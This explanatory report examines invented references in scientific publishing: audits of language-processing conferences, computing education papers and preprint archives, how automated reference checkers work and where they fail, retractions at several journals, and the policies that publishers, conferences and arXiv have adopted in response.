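The other audit's estimate could be too high if real references have become harder to match since 2022, for example because databases haven't yet indexed the newest papers. It is probably closer than the *Lancet* count to the true number of invented references, but the *Lancet* count is better evidence that particular references are invented. Both audits mostly miss references that combine a real title with the wrong authors.

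### Conferences on language processing and computing education

In smaller audits, researchers can check suspicious references by hand. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined all 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language processing. Their program extracted about 742,000 references and flagged 4,104 that seemed to cite a paper in the field but had no close match in the databases. They then checked the 2,950 papers containing these references, stopping at the first invented reference they found in each.

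They found 295 affected papers, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. Of these, 154 were from EMNLP 2025, the most recent meeting, and made up 3.7% of its papers. More than 100 of the 154 were in the main proceedings or its companion volume, not in workshops, so they had passed the conference's regular peer review.

In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) examined 113,588 references from computing education papers published since 2021. They checked 464 suspicious ones by hand and found 30 invented references in 14 papers, all from 2025 or 2026. At the field's largest conference, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of the papers had at least one. The true total could be much higher because, among references that matched no record in the publisher's library, the team checked only those that appeared to cite a computing education venue.

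Thirteen of the 30 references were entirely invented. The other 17 had a real title but at least one false author, and sometimes the wrong venue or year. A search for one of these titles would find a real paper, so the reader would also have to compare the authors to spot the error.

### Whom invented references credit

An invented reference can credit a real researcher with work that doesn't exist. Yin and colleagues compared the authors named in arXiv's unmatched references with those in real references from the same month and field. Names in the unmatched references were 22.2% less likely to match an existing researcher. Those that did match belonged to researchers who had, on average, 68.8% more papers and 58.3% more citations than researchers named in real references. Male names were also 7.6% more common in the unmatched references.

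The real references in the affected papers were also skewed towards prominent authors, like those that models chose in the experiments on citation choice. This suggests that some of these references came from a model too, though the writers may simply have preferred famous papers.

Researchers who published invented references tended to be less experienced. The last authors on these papers, often the senior members of a team, had published 27% to 73% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers, depending on the archive. Invented references were also more common in papers by single authors and small teams. Newcomers are less likely to notice that a famous researcher never wrote a cited paper, and small teams have fewer people who might spot the error.

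In the *Lancet* audit, 91% of affected papers had only one or two invented references, so a reader who samples five references from a long list will usually miss the problem. In one paper, however, 18 of 30 references appeared to be invented.

Researchers may never find out that an invented reference credits them. In March 2026, the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* emailed the professor Sarah Richardson about an invented reference involving her work. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) reports that the message surprised her, although she had seen such references in her students' work.

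### How 17% became 0.14%

*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors* (İlter, 2026) corrects one of the highest published rates of invented references. İlter had reported in January 2026 that 17.0% of the references in 50 survey papers on language models led to no existing work. After a reader asked how that figure fitted with others in the paper, İlter checked the same surveys again, using the references in the authors' source files instead of the PDFs. Of the 9,012 references that could be checked, 13 (0.14%) were invented.

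Most of the original errors came from converting PDFs to text. The conversion often lost the space after a DOI, so the program looked up the DOI and the next word as a single code, and the lookup failed. The program also treated fragments of tables and captions as references, and it extracted no references from 16 of the 50 papers.

The first audit classified 939 references as "phantoms". At least 652 of them were real works that the second audit matched automatically, and 208 matched no entry in the source files. None of the 939 was invented, and the first audit missed all 13 invented references.

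The automatic stage of the second audit also performed poorly. It marked 49 references as likely inventions, but these included only five of the 13 invented references. The other eight resembled real works closely enough to count as partial matches. Two of them had the correct arXiv number of the paper they distorted, so looking up the number would have seemed to confirm them. İlter found the eight by reading the entries, with help from Claude, but no second person checked the decisions. The 0.14% is also only a rough guide to other surveys, because 11 of the 13 invented references were in two papers.

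Any audit that treats a failed search as an invented reference can make the same mistake as the first version. Sakai and colleagues avoided it by checking their flagged papers by hand, and found an invented reference in only one in ten. Yin and colleagues used the level before language models as a baseline to cancel out errors that stay constant over time. Their estimate would be wrong only if such errors have become more or less common, and only by the size of that change.

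### How reference checkers work

Authors and editors can use programs that check references automatically. A typical checker extracts the reference list from a PDF, splits each entry into title, authors, year and identifier, and searches several databases for a match. Many then score how similar the two titles are. Sakai and colleagues used this formula:

similarity = 1 − (single-character changes needed ÷ length of the longer title)

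They flagged any reference whose best match scored below 0.9. This rule can fail in both directions, as two hypothetical examples show. Suppose an author cites "Sleep in night nursing" as "Sleep in night nurses". Turning one title into the other takes three character changes, and the longer title has 22 characters, so the score is 1 − 3/22, or 0.86, and the checker flags a real paper.

A chatbot might invent "Effects of night shift work on blood pressure in hospital porters" when the database has a real paper with the same title except that it ends in "nurses". The titles differ by only four changes among 65 characters, so the score is 0.94 and the invented paper passes. İlter's second audit reduced this risk by also requiring every important word in the cited title to have a close counterpart in the record.

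Badalova and Mayr tested five checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had verified 71 of the references as real and found problems in the other 33, including titles that didn't exist and real works with wrong details.

| Checker | Problem references flagged, of 33 | Real references wrongly flagged, of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
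| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one problem reference, but it wrongly flagged half of the real ones. An author with 60 references could take an afternoon to check the 30 or so that it flags. The false alarms would be a serious burden for a publisher. Yin and colleagues estimate that one in 370 references in PubMed Central is invented, or about 27 in every 10,000. With the same error rates as in the test, RefChecker would flag 26 of those 27, along with about 5,000 real references. The test was small, so the false alarm rate in ordinary use could be quite different.

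The databases behind these checkers also contain errors. In the computing education audit, the team closely examined 828 references whose authors seemed not to match the publisher's records. In 229 of them, the paper's reference was correct and the publisher's data were wrong. Google Scholar can also list papers that don't exist, because it creates entries from other papers' reference lists. Sakai and colleagues found one such entry for a supposed 2024 ACL paper, which at least two papers had cited. A checker that accepts any Google Scholar entry would pass this reference.

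A good checker should therefore have separate lists for references it couldn't check and references it didn't find. It should also show the record it matched to each reference, so the user can compare the authors.

### The retracted PNAS commentary

On September 29, 2025, the journal *PNAS* published a commentary on immune tissue in the membranes around the ageing brain. It retracted the article on July 6, 2026. *Whose Fault?* (translated title; Li Xiangyu and Mei Bao, 2026) describes the retraction notice.

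The editors had noticed references that they couldn't verify. Most of the dozen or so references did not appear in public databases. The two authors said they had used Microsoft Copilot to convert a list of PubMed numbers into formatted references and had not checked the results before submitting the article. They had also used AI to generate a figure, which broke the journal's rules on images.

If the authors' account is correct, the mistake arose when they formatted the references, not when they searched for papers. They already had the PubMed numbers, each of which identifies one article. Ordinary reference software can use that number to download the article's record, but a language model that doesn't look it up can only produce a guess. Researchers who find all their papers in PubMed can still publish invented references if they let a chatbot format the list.

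In another case, the problem does seem to have come from the search for sources. In May 2026, the *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted a paper by an American high school student who had used AI to find and understand sources without checking the references. The journal also found evidence that someone had manipulated the peer review, but gave no details.

In May 2026, the editors of the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published an editorial on academic freedom. At least nine of its 31 references either cited articles that don't exist or gave the wrong journal or authors, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026) reports that the publisher, Taylor & Francis, retracted the editorial in November after the editors couldn't explain the errors.

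The large audits would count all three cases the same way, because an invented reference looks the same whether it came from a search, from formatting or from a paper mill (a business that sells fake research papers). Topaz and colleagues name paper mills, deliberate misconduct and careless use of AI as possible causes, but can't say how much each contributes. An author could also have copied an invented reference from Google Scholar or another paper without using AI.

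The timing of the rise is good evidence that language models caused much of it. Yin and colleagues also found more unmatched references in papers whose abstracts showed stronger signs of AI writing. But those signs don't show what else the authors used AI for, so the audits can't measure how often AI literature searches put invented references into print.

### What journals, conferences and arXiv do

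Publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the affected papers when Topaz and colleagues checked in February 2026. Two former editors of medical journals, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, argue that journals should retract any paper with an invented reference, because authors are responsible for everything in it. Topaz would retract a paper if its conclusions depend on invented references, and correct it if it has one or two incidental ones. That distinction is harder to apply to a literature review, because the cited papers are its evidence.

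Some journals now check references before publication. Li and Mei report that the *Science* journals use automated tools and had found no invented references in their published papers, and that the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* also have tools for this. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it sends papers with suspicious references back to their authors, and usually rejects a paper if more than a small proportion of its references are suspicious.

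Conferences have become stricter too. Final checks at ACL 2026 found references to nonexistent works in more than 100 accepted papers, and the organisers issued a statement on rejecting such papers. Sakai and colleagues had argued against immediate penalties, partly because authors can pick up invented references from databases. They would prefer to give authors a tool for checking references before submission.

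On October 31, 2025, arXiv announced that its computer science section would accept review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. It said that language models had made such papers quick to write and that its volunteer moderators could not keep up. According to Denny and colleagues, arXiv has since proposed long bans for authors who submit invented references.

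The peer review requirement reduces the number of papers that moderators have to read, but peer review removes few invented references. Yin and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv pass its moderation. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to journal publication and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there after peer review.
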